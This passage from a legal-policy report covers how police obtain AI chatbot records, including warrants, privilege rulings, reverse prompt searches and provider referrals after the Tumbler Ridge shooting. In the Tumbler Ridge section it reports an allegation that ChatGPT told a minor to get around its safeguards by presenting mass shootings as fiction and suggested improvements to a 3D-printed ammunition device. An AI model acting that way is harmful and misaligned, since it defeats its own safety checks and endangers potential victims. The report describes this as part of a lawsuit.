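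Constitutional objections are harder for a company to bring on a user's behalf. In 2017, a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Microsoft could not assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, although it could challenge gag orders as restrictions on its own speech. Users may also have a free-speech argument. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) cite a 2023 ruling in which Colorado's highest court required "scrupulous exactitude" in warrants for search histories because searching involves free expression. They argue that this applies more strongly to prompts, in which people often reason at length. Users can raise these arguments before disclosure only if they know about the demand.

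### A demand from start to finish

Suppose a man named Martin Hale tells a chatbot that he wants to hurt a former manager and asks when the office car park empties. Six weeks later, someone sets fire to the manager's car. A detective has Hale's email address and sends the provider a grand jury subpoena for "all records" of his account. The provider holds his name, card details and login history, 14 months of chats, two flags with violence scores, a machine-written summary, and a note in which a reviewer dismissed one flag because Hale seemed to be writing a novel.

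The provider's staff first check that the detective is genuine, since an impostor with a convincing letter could get Hale's home address. OpenAI accepts government demands only through an online portal, and Microsoft's portal is open only to vetted agencies. Anthropic takes requests by email, and its *Law Enforcement Requests* page asks for the agency's address, the name of the court or police department, and a contact person. Staff should confirm these details through a phone number or address they have found independently.

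Next, they sort the records and check which ones the subpoena covers. It covers Hale's name, card details, IP addresses and login times, but not his chats, the summary or a reviewer's note that describes what he wrote. A cautious provider would also hold back the scores, since their status is unsettled. The provider sends the account data and tells the detective that the rest requires a warrant. In the meantime, the detective can ask the provider to preserve the chats.

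The detective returns with a warrant for everything in the account since Hale opened it. The 14 months of chats also cover his divorce and his daughter's illness, so the provider asks to limit the warrant to the period between his dismissal and the fire. A limit by date protects Hale better than a limit by subject, because investigators commonly receive the whole set of electronic records and then search it for what the warrant describes. A subject limit would apply only after they already had the chats about his daughter. Suppose the detective agrees, and the judge approves a ten-week window.

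Unless there is a gag order, the provider now notifies Hale and gives him time to object. It then produces only what the warrant specifies. If the warrant covers prompts and responses but does not mention safety records, the provider withholds the flags, scores and notes.

A warrant that asked for "flags and classifier scores" would give the police the scores without the human reviewer's notes. A violence score of 0.94 looks damning if the reader can't see the note explaining that the conversation was probably fiction. The provider should tell the prosecutor that a related review record exists, so that the prosecutor can ask the judge to include it.

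Finally, staff log who made the demand, the legal instrument used to make it, what the provider withheld and released, and whether the provider told Hale. If there is a gag order, the log should include its expiry date so that staff remember to send the delayed notice.

### How the providers' policies differ

OpenAI has one of the clearer policies among the AI companies. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI requires a warrant for content and asks for the name of the responsible officer, the categories of records, and the period they cover. It notifies users before disclosure unless the law forbids it, there is an emergency, or notice would be "counterproductive", such as when an account has been hacked.

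Anthropic promises to disclose data only under "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, except in emergencies, but it does not state that content requires a warrant. EFF, the digital rights group, has asked the company to be more precise. Anthropic gives a search warrant as its example of a demand for content in its statistics, so its practice may well match OpenAI's. It also notifies users, with some exceptions, such as when children are at risk.

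The rules of SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI, are the least clear. The company requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without saying which records need which, and its law enforcement page does not promise to notify users. The social network X, where many people use the company's chatbot Grok, has *Guidelines for law enforcement* that require a search warrant for the contents of communications and provide for notice to users. The protection these rules give a Grok user may therefore depend on which of the two companies receives the demand.

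Google and Meta, which run Gemini and Meta AI, have long required US authorities to get a warrant for content and told users about demands where the law allows. They developed those rules for email and social media. Microsoft has similar rules, and when a demand concerns a business customer, it always tries to send investigators to that customer. Anthropic generally does this too, so a business customer such as a bank or law firm can contest the demand with its own lawyers.

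Companies can change these policies. *Anthropic's New Privacy Policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's help page promises more than its binding privacy policy, and that the binding text will prevail under pressure. If a company changed its policy, the constitutional argument for requiring a warrant for content would still apply. Notice to the user is less secure, because in most cases the company chooses whether to give it.

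### What the published figures show

| Provider and period | Type of demand | Requests | Requests where it disclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 (75%) |
| | Content | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 (65%) |
| | Content | 75 | 62 (83%) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | Not stated |
| | Content | 146 | Not stated |
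| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| | Content | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | All consumer services | 27,412 | About 18,200 (66%) |
| | Business customers | 190 | 94 (49%) |

Demand is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 lists 13 requests for content. A year later OpenAI received 75, and its *Trust & transparency* page shows almost double that for the first half of 2026. These numbers are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and in spring 2026 Pfefferkorn called them "shockingly minuscule". Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. As of July 2026, the latest report on its transparency page was the *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025.

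The disclosure rates are difficult to compare. A low rate could mean that a company resists demands, receives many defective ones, or has no matching records. Microsoft reports that it rejected 20.6% of consumer requests and found no data for another 13%. OpenAI and Anthropic do not separate these outcomes, so Anthropic's 35% rate is not evidence that it resists demands more than OpenAI does. Microsoft's totals cover all its services, including Outlook and Xbox, and it gives no separate count for its Copilot chatbot. Google and Meta also report only company-wide totals, so readers can learn little from them about Gemini or Meta AI. SpaceXSI's law enforcement page gives no figures.

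The number of requests also doesn't show how many people they affect. OpenAI's 146 disclosures of non-content data in late 2025 covered 307 accounts, and its 62 disclosures of content covered 84. OpenAI might have disclosed a single chat from one of those 84 accounts and several years of chats from another. National security figures are even less precise because US law allows companies to publish only ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security demands for the same period. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported fewer than 500 FISA orders for content, but they affected at least 33,500 accounts across its services.

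None of the three companies reports how often it handed over flags, scores or reviewers' notes, so their reports don't show whether safety monitoring has created a new source of evidence for the police. The counts also exclude cases that a company refers to the police on its own initiative. Civil demands from private lawsuits are separate too, and OpenAI handles them through a different process (OpenAI, 2026).

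### Criminal cases

Police often get chats without asking the AI company, usually by searching a suspect's phone or computer, and this is the largest gap in the figures. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, a number that is probably too low because much evidence never becomes public. Investigators found ChatGPT images of a burning city on the phone of the man accused of starting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. A federal judge refused to exclude the images, according to Law360's *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*.

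The FBI went to the provider for the prompts of Simon Tuck, whom it accused of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* cites an FBI affidavit alleging that Tuck secretly filmed the woman exercising, used Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of her, and made false reports that sent armed police to the couple's home. Court Watch describes a search warrant for X, whereas Pfefferkorn describes one served on xAI. The FBI got a warrant even though xAI's published rules did not clearly require one.

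In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors accused Richard Kim, the former head of the company Zero Edge, of misusing investors' money, and obtained a warrant for his ChatGPT records. On 15 June 2026, his lawyers asked the court to quash the warrant, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose their defence strategy. Lee (2026) reports in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had ruled.

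Schofield then refused to quash the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she did not decide whether the chats were privileged but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. This approach is workable because a provider usually can't tell which of a user's chats relate to his lawyer's advice. Notice also had practical value, since Kim could not have contested the warrant in advance without knowing about it.

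### Why claims of legal privilege have mostly failed

Privilege is stronger than the warrant requirement because it can keep a conversation from the police even when they have enough evidence for a valid warrant. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit or trial.

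The leading decision on chatbots concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on possible defences. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude when it searched his home, so Anthropic did not have to produce anything.

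In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both forms of protection. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff thought it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but noted that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude and that Claude disclaims giving such advice. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. He had also waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude.

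Rakoff's finding that Claude is not a lawyer is hard to dispute, but his finding on confidentiality is weaker, because lawyers and clients routinely exchange privileged email through companies whose terms also allow some disclosure. Four months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court declined to treat people as giving up privacy in their data when they use a company's service. *Chatrie* concerned the Fourth Amendment, so it does not overrule Rakoff, but future defendants can cite it. Rakoff also left open a possible exception to his ruling. If a lawyer directs the client to use Claude, Claude might count as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant hired to help with a case can.

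Work product claims are more likely to succeed in civil cases. Rakoff limited the doctrine to material that lawyers prepare or request, and disagreed with an earlier ruling from his own court that had protected a party's own work. In June 2026, a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a business dispute because the records were legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The rulings differ partly because the federal and New York rules for civil cases expressly cover material that a party prepares for himself.

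### Whether to create an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI should have protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. The best legal model is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. The Court reasoned that patients would not speak openly without the privilege, so courts would lose little evidence by granting it, and the public would gain from better mental health care. EFF similarly expects people to hold back from asking chatbots for help if their chats lack protection. A privilege might matter most to people who can't afford a lawyer or other professional and may have only a chatbot to confide in.

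Ira Robbins, in an essay that Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot has no licence that could be revoked, but supporters of a privilege can answer that a legislature could impose duties of confidentiality on the company instead. However, AI companies currently reserve the right to read flagged chats and report some users to the police. If they retained that right, a privilege would keep conversations out of court but leave the company free to disclose them.

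The reasoning in *Jaffee* also fits chatbots poorly. People already confide in them on a huge scale without any privilege, so creating one would block the use of a lot of evidence that is available today. Some of it is evidence of serious crimes, such as the prompts in the Tuck case. Exceptions for chats about planning a crime would help, but judges would have to examine many private chats to apply them.

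A general AI privilege seems hard to justify because a warrant requirement with tight date limits can prevent most unjustified searches. There is a better case for a narrow rule covering people who use a chatbot to prepare their own legal defence. Heppner would have had a stronger claim to protection for his reports if he had written them in a notebook for his lawyer, and his choice of tool seems a poor reason to treat them differently.

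## Judging a demand that starts from a prompt and asks who wrote it

In a reverse prompt search, investigators give the provider the text of a prompt and ask who wrote it. They start without a name, unlike the detective in the Hale case, who already had a suspect's email address.

Police developed this approach with other kinds of data. The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* started from a place and a time. In a keyword warrant, police name a search term, such as the address of a house that burned down, and ask who searched for it.

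The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how Google answers a keyword warrant. Staff write a text query and run it against billions of daily search records. The results usually include longer searches that contain the term, so a warrant for "123 Main Street" would also return "condos at 123 Main Street". Google removes the account names and gives police the searches, with their times and approximate locations. Police choose the relevant searches, and Google names the users who made them, sometimes only after a second warrant.

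An AI company could follow the same steps, but the results would reveal more than one-line search records do, because a matching prompt is part of a conversation. Removing the account name does little to hide the identity of a user who has told the chatbot where he works and his children's names.

### The 2025 warrant to OpenAI

In the only publicly known reverse prompt search, the federal agency Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several sites hosting child sexual abuse material on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant application said that investigators knew only his online username.

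The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. Two of these exchanges had nothing to do with the crimes. In one, he asked, "what would happen if sherlock holmes met q from star trek?" Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes the other, about a 200,000-word poem, in which ChatGPT produced a sample in the style of Donald Trump about his love for the song "Y.M.C.A."

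In September 2025, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt he had entered on about 18 April and by ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to disclose his names, account credentials, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying information for April 2025. Forbes, which found the warrant after a court in Maine unsealed it, reported that the government also sought his other conversations and payment data. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's contents are not public.

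Agents may have identified him without the spreadsheet. The criminal complaint, which Gizmodo quotes, relies on what he told the undercover agent about where he had lived, his work for a military base, and being too overweight for the military to hire him. Agents checked the last point with military recruiters, who remembered an applicant with the same problem. These clues led them to a 36-year-old man who had worked on a US Air Force base in Germany.

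Accounts of the case differ on how much ChatGPT's data helped. According to the headline of heise online's *Precedent*, the data identified the suspect, and Abdalla writes that the request helped solve the case. Gizmodo reports that the government didn't ask for identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of the warrant, though investigators may have identified him after applying for it. The public evidence shows that OpenAI can find an account from a prompt, but it is unclear whether police needed that help.

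### Why this warrant was narrow

Pfefferkorn, who is generally critical of reverse searches, considers this one properly scoped. The agents had strong evidence that the person they were looking for ran the sites, and he had told them he used ChatGPT. They used the prompt only to find his account, much as police use a licence plate to find a car's owner. In a typical keyword warrant, the search term is itself the reason for suspicion. Someone who looked up the address of a burned house could be the arsonist, but also a party guest or a pizza driver.

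ChatGPT's replies also made identifying the wrong user very unlikely. The warrant required a match with one specific prompt and two specific, lengthy replies. Two people might ask the same question about Sherlock Holmes, but chatbots vary their wording, so they would almost never receive the same long answer.

The warrant was less narrow about what the government could collect once OpenAI had found the account. If Forbes is right that it covered his other conversations, the agents could read chats that had no known connection to the crimes. A judge could have split the request, approving the disclosure of his identity first and of his conversations only after the agents explained why they needed them.

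### How many people a looser search would expose

Suppose police know one sentence that an offender typed, but not the chatbot's reply. The provider has 1 billion accounts, and 1 in 5 million of them entered that sentence in the past year. A search for the sentence returns 200 accounts, so it exposes 199 other people to find the offender.

The number depends heavily on how the provider matches the text. If police are unsure of the wording, they may ask for any prompt with the same meaning. The provider can find these by using a model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searching for similar lists. Suppose this makes matches 50 times as common. The table also shows the effect of limiting the search to one week, assuming matches are spread evenly over the year.

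| What the provider looks for | Accounts exposed | Chance that any one of them is the offender's |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence, whole year | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Exact sentence, one week | About 4 | About 1 in 4 |
| Any paraphrase, whole year | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any paraphrase, one week | About 190 | About 1 in 190 |
| Exact sentence and a long exact reply | 1 | Close to certain |

A date limit greatly reduces the number of people exposed, but only if police know roughly when the offender was writing. It helps less after a crime that makes the news, because thousands of people may ask about it in the same week. Searching for an exact phrase exposes few people but misses an offender who used slightly different words.

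The table assumes that the offender used this chatbot. If he used another company's chatbot, or none, every person exposed is innocent. Police might also send the same demand to several companies, which would multiply the number of innocent people exposed.

Real reverse searches have varied just as widely. A Pennsylvania keyword warrant covering one week of searches for a rape victim's name and address produced 14 IP addresses. The *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in *Chatrie*, cites a Wisconsin case in which two warrants for phone-location data returned 44,000 devices. It also names Zachary McCoy and Jorge Molina, who had to hire lawyers to clear themselves after geofence searches led police to wrongly suspect them.

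### Probable cause and particularity

The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether the geofence warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. Its validity depends on probable cause and on particularity, which means a description precise enough to stop police from searching at will.

The main dispute about probable cause is whether it must exist for the database or for each person in the results. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that it needed only good reason to believe that Google held information that would help solve the robbery. The eight professors cited *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) in reply. In that case, police with a warrant to search a tavern also searched its customers, and the Supreme Court held that the police needed probable cause for each person they searched.

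The 2025 warrant to OpenAI passes both tests. A search that returns 200 accounts could pass only the government's test, because a 1 in 200 chance is far too low to justify searching any one person. The weekly search with four matches is a closer case. The Supreme Court has called probable cause a "fluid concept" and has never set a numerical threshold for it, so a judge might accept that search if police had other evidence to tell the four apart.

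Even the government's version requires some evidence that the offender used the service. The government had that evidence in *Chatrie* because cameras had recorded the robber apparently talking on a phone. Police investigating an arson usually have no reason to think the arsonist consulted a chatbot, let alone a particular one. As chatbots become more common, prosecutors may argue that almost everyone uses them, as almost everyone carries a phone. Judges should be wary of that argument, because carrying a phone automatically leaves a location record, while most offenders who use chatbots will not have discussed their crimes with them.

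A demand that quotes an exact sentence and sets a narrow date range is about as particular as a demand can be. A demand for "prompts about arson" is less particular because someone has to decide which prompts count. Paraphrase matching has the same problem, though it is less visible. An engineer must choose a threshold for how similar two prompts have to be, and that choice can turn 200 results into 10,000. If the warrant does not specify the threshold, the company or the police will in effect decide how many people to search.

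### What courts have said about keyword warrants

As of May 2026, no federal court had issued a binding ruling on reverse chatbot warrants, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two state supreme courts have ruled on keyword warrants, and a federal appeals court has ruled on geofence warrants.

The Colorado case, *People v. Seymour* (2023), arose from a fatal house fire. Police obtained information from Google about five IP addresses linked to devices that had searched for the house's address in the two weeks before the fire. The defendant argued that the warrant was too broad because Google had to search its whole database. The court disagreed because it found that the search terms acted as a filter and "dramatically reduce[d]" the intrusion. It did not decide whether police needed probable cause for each user, and it admitted the evidence because police had relied on the warrant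 in good faith.

In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi took the opposite view of a geofence warrant. The court held that it was a general warrant because Google had to check 592 million accounts to answer it, even though the final list was short. General warrants give open-ended authority to search, which the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish. That reasoning would make every reverse prompt search unconstitutional, perhaps including the one in the child exploitation case, since OpenAI presumably had to search many accounts to find one.

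The Colorado approach makes more sense for prompts. If software searches a billion accounts for a sentence and reports one match, nobody learns anything about the other accounts. But this protects people only if the search is narrow, so judges who follow Colorado need to examine how many accounts are likely to match before they approve a warrant.

In the Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the 14 IP addresses led police to John Kurtz, whom a jury convicted of attacks on several women. The lead opinion held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches because they can avoid leaving a record, such as by using a library. That opinion carries less authority than a majority opinion would. Kim notes in *No Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Unprotected Google Searches* that it was an opinion announcing the judgment, the form judges use when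 their reasoning lacks a majority. Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about optional phone features. The UNC School of Government thinks *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to search terms.

Donohue (2025) dissented in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*. She considered Google a necessity of modern life and would have held that the state constitution protects online searches. She also found that the police had not shown probable cause. Kurtz had argued that nothing suggested the attacker had used Google to plan the crime. That objection is strong, even though the police guessed correctly in this case, and it would apply to most reverse prompt searches.

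### The case for reverse searches

The best argument for reverse searches is that they can solve serious crimes when police have no suspect. Fan (2024), in *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure*, calls keyword and geofence warrants powerful strategies in such cases. In Pennsylvania, police had failed to identify anyone before they went to Google, and the investigation that followed connected Kurtz to other attacks. A ban would leave some offenders free to attack again, though it is unclear how many. The Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

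Supporters also say disclosure in stages limits the intrusion, because police get names only at the end. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ urges Supreme Court to uphold legality of geofence warrants*, the Justice Department described this as a three-step process before a magistrate judge.

In *Chatrie*, however, the magistrate was involved only at the start, and Justice Jackson objected to this. She pointed out that the warrant had officers "attempt to narrow down the list" but gave them no criteria and did not require them to succeed. The officers chose nine users to examine more closely, three of whom had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

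Her objection is even more relevant to prompts. At the second stage of a prompt search, police would probably want to read the conversations around each match, to tell whether the user was planning arson or writing a novel about it. They would then be reading the private thoughts of people they had no reason to suspect.

A judge can fix much of this by first requiring the provider to report only the number of matches. If there are 10,000, the judge can refuse the warrant before anyone reads the conversations. If there are four, the police can return with specific reasons for seeing each conversation, then return again before they get names. The extra steps are practical because police have already taken similar ones. The Congressional Research Service describes a Minnesota detective who got a further warrant before asking Google for identities, and police in the Colorado case also used a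 series of warrants. In an emergency, such as a threatened attack, police can sometimes search without a warrant, and the majority in *Chatrie* left that exception in place.

Usually only the provider can challenge a reverse warrant before disclosing anything. OpenAI requires demands to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which gives it a reason to reject a demand whose prompt matches 200 people. But this is company policy, and Pfefferkorn asks how OpenAI would apply it to a warrant that matched several accounts. She also asks whether the company would fight a demand based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status.

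Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests that a provider should decide early how to handle such demands. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. According to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, it eventually objected to more than 3,000 on constitutional grounds. It also moved the location data onto users' phones.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act allows them

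Ohm (2026) argues in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* that reverse searches are probably unlawful whether or not they violate the Constitution, because the SCA does not authorise them. The statute's wording gives this view some support. Its section on account records refers to information about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which sounds like someone the government has already identified. A prosecutor could answer that the singular normally includes the plural under federal rules of interpretation, and that the SCA does not explicitly require police to know the customer's name.

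The argument is plausible but untested for chatbots. The Homeland Security agent cited the SCA in the application for the OpenAI warrant, but no judge has published an opinion on whether the SCA allowed the request. If courts decide that the SCA does not cover chatbots, the government could not rely on it for a reverse search but might try the general rules for search warrants instead.

Ohm would have Congress add a section that bans reverse searches by default and permits only listed types, beginning with geofence warrants. Police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show they needed the search, and a judge would supervise each stage. The law would also cap the number of people a company could identify. Reverse prompt searches would stay illegal until Congress added them to the list. The cap is a good idea because it directly addresses the main harm. A complete ban on prompt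 searches seems too strict, since it could rule out a demand like the 2025 one, which pointed to a single account whose owner was already a suspect. Utah has passed restrictions on geofence and keyword warrants.

### Asking for a flag category instead of a prompt

The eight professors expect police to ask AI companies questions such as who "chatted about lighting a building on fire" in a particular area and time. With most databases, the company would have to build a way to answer. An AI company with a safety system may already have one, because its classifiers sort conversations by topic as they arrive. A "weapons" flag works as an index entry, and the list of accounts under it exists before any crime takes place. Police could name the category and a city without knowing any of the words the offender typed.

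A company can object that comparing a prompt with years of conversations would be a heavy burden, but it can hardly make that objection to sorting a table of flags. Users therefore lose a practical protection against broad searches. Because scores can be kept longer than conversations, a search by category could also reach people whose chats no longer exist.

Suppose a classifier has flagged 1 in 10,000 accounts for weapons. Out of 1 billion accounts, that is 100,000 people, many of them hunters, novelists, gamers or history students. In a city with a thousandth of the users, police would receive about 100 names. All those people would have in common is that software flagged them for possibly breaking a company's rules, which are not the same as criminal law.

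Such a demand would fail any serious test of probable cause unless police had evidence linking the offender to both the service and the category. "Accounts flagged for weapons" is also less precise than it sounds, because the company decides what the category covers and what score triggers a flag, and it may change both. Two identical warrants served a month apart could therefore expose very different groups of people.

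The greater danger is that the government might not seek a warrant. If a court treated flags and scores as account records, investigators could ask for the whole list with a 2703(d) order or try a subpoena. Providers should insist on a warrant, as they should for a single user's scores.

No demand for a flag category is publicly known, and in November 2026 Abdalla still used the 2025 warrant to illustrate reverse prompt searches. Courts can keep warrants sealed, so others may exist. OpenAI's figures make a very large one unlikely, at least through the end of 2025. In the second half of that year, OpenAI disclosed data from fewer than 400 accounts in response to ordinary government requests. That count excludes national security demands and might not include accounts whose names OpenAI had removed.

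## Deciding when to report a user to the police

A provider's staff decide whether a user is dangerous enough to report to the police, and no judge reviews their decision first. Much of the current debate about these reports comes from a case in which OpenAI decided not to report a user.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. The company's vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

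After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

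Two weeks later, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them very quickly, The Logic reported. Within two days, O'Leary conceded by letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

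Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California, alleging negligence. In this litigation, Judge Corley found on 3 December that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) applies to ChatGPT. The dispute is only partly about the missing police referral. Corley described a "central issue" as how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health, the Canadian Press reported. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. If that report is accurate, safer answers might have mattered as much as a call to the police.

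The plaintiffs will probably also have to show that a referral would have made a difference. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said after the shooting that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. OpenAI could argue that the police already knew about her and still did not prevent the attack. The plaintiffs could reply that officers who knew this history would have recognized more danger in her chats than OpenAI's reviewers did. This reply is persuasive, because the main reason to make a referral is to let the police combine a company's partial evidence with what they already know.

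### What providers now report

In 2025, OpenAI said that people reviewed threats of serious harm to others and referred extreme cases to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI now notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The main change is that reviewers no longer require a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

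The new wording is still hard to apply. OpenAI says that even without those details there may be "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". A reviewer could refer a doubtful case because the risk need only be "potential", or leave it alone because the violence must be "imminent". Under this wording, the decision whether to refer Van Rootselaar's account would depend heavily on that reading, since the attack came about eight months after the ban.

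A provider that changes its threshold also has to decide what to do about old cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so some of the work probably came before the shooting, but it did not lead the company to report the account it had banned in June. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said OpenAI would apply its new standards retroactively, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this. A provider that lowers its threshold should at least recheck the accounts it has banned for violence, because its reviewers have already identified those users as the most worrying.

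OpenAI has treated suicide differently. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's earlier position that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI now offers other forms of help, including alerting parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress.

Other large providers describe their thresholds in more general terms. Anthropic's rules allow it to disclose data without legal process in an emergency. Google and Meta have similar policies covering threats of death or serious physical injury. These policies cover when a company may disclose data, but not how a reviewer should handle a user who writes about shootings for weeks and never names a victim.

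OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI received only 146 government requests for content in the first half of the year, so referrals may now bring more ChatGPT users to the attention of the police than warrants do. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how much of a conversation it sends with a referral.

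OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would be how many referrals led police to a real plan and how many led them to someone harmless. OpenAI would need the police to share these outcomes, and could ask them to with each referral.

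### The emergency exception

The SCA bans providers from volunteering customers' messages, but section 2702 makes an exception when the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The provider may then hand over communications relating to the emergency, and a parallel exception covers account records. Neither exception requires disclosure, so the provider may refuse a police request for help in an emergency and wait for a warrant.

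The exception fits a user who says he is driving to his ex-wife's house with a gun. It fits less well when a user has a violent preoccupation but no apparent plan, though OpenAI's more flexible criteria are meant to catch such users. OpenAI has argued in court that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. If OpenAI is right, each referral of a violent user has to satisfy this exception or another one, and a reviewer should record why the case could not wait. If other courts adopt Corley's finding, the SCA will not limit referrals, and users will have to rely on company policy and other privacy laws.

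Referrals abroad are more complicated. The SCA defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so the exception does not clearly allow a provider to send conversations directly to foreign police. In a recent Brazilian case, OpenAI gave its information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police to speed up referrals. A provider that considers itself covered by the SCA should work out in advance whether it can send the text of a chat to such a contact or has to go through a US agency.

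Impostors also forge emergency requests from the police, because these requests are urgent and come without a judge's signature. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had sent forged requests. Staff should verify emergency requests like any others, since calling the agency back takes only minutes.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Federal law requires one kind of report, under 18 U.S.C. 2258A: a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that Congress has given special duties, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, so a conversation without images can trigger it. For the largest providers, a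 knowing and wilful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

Once a provider submits a report, it must preserve the contents for one year. The period was 90 days until Congress extended it in 2024, partly because investigators often could not get to a report in time. The duty overrides some of the strongest privacy terms that AI companies sell. OpenAI, for example, keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as potential abuse material, even when a business customer has zero data retention.

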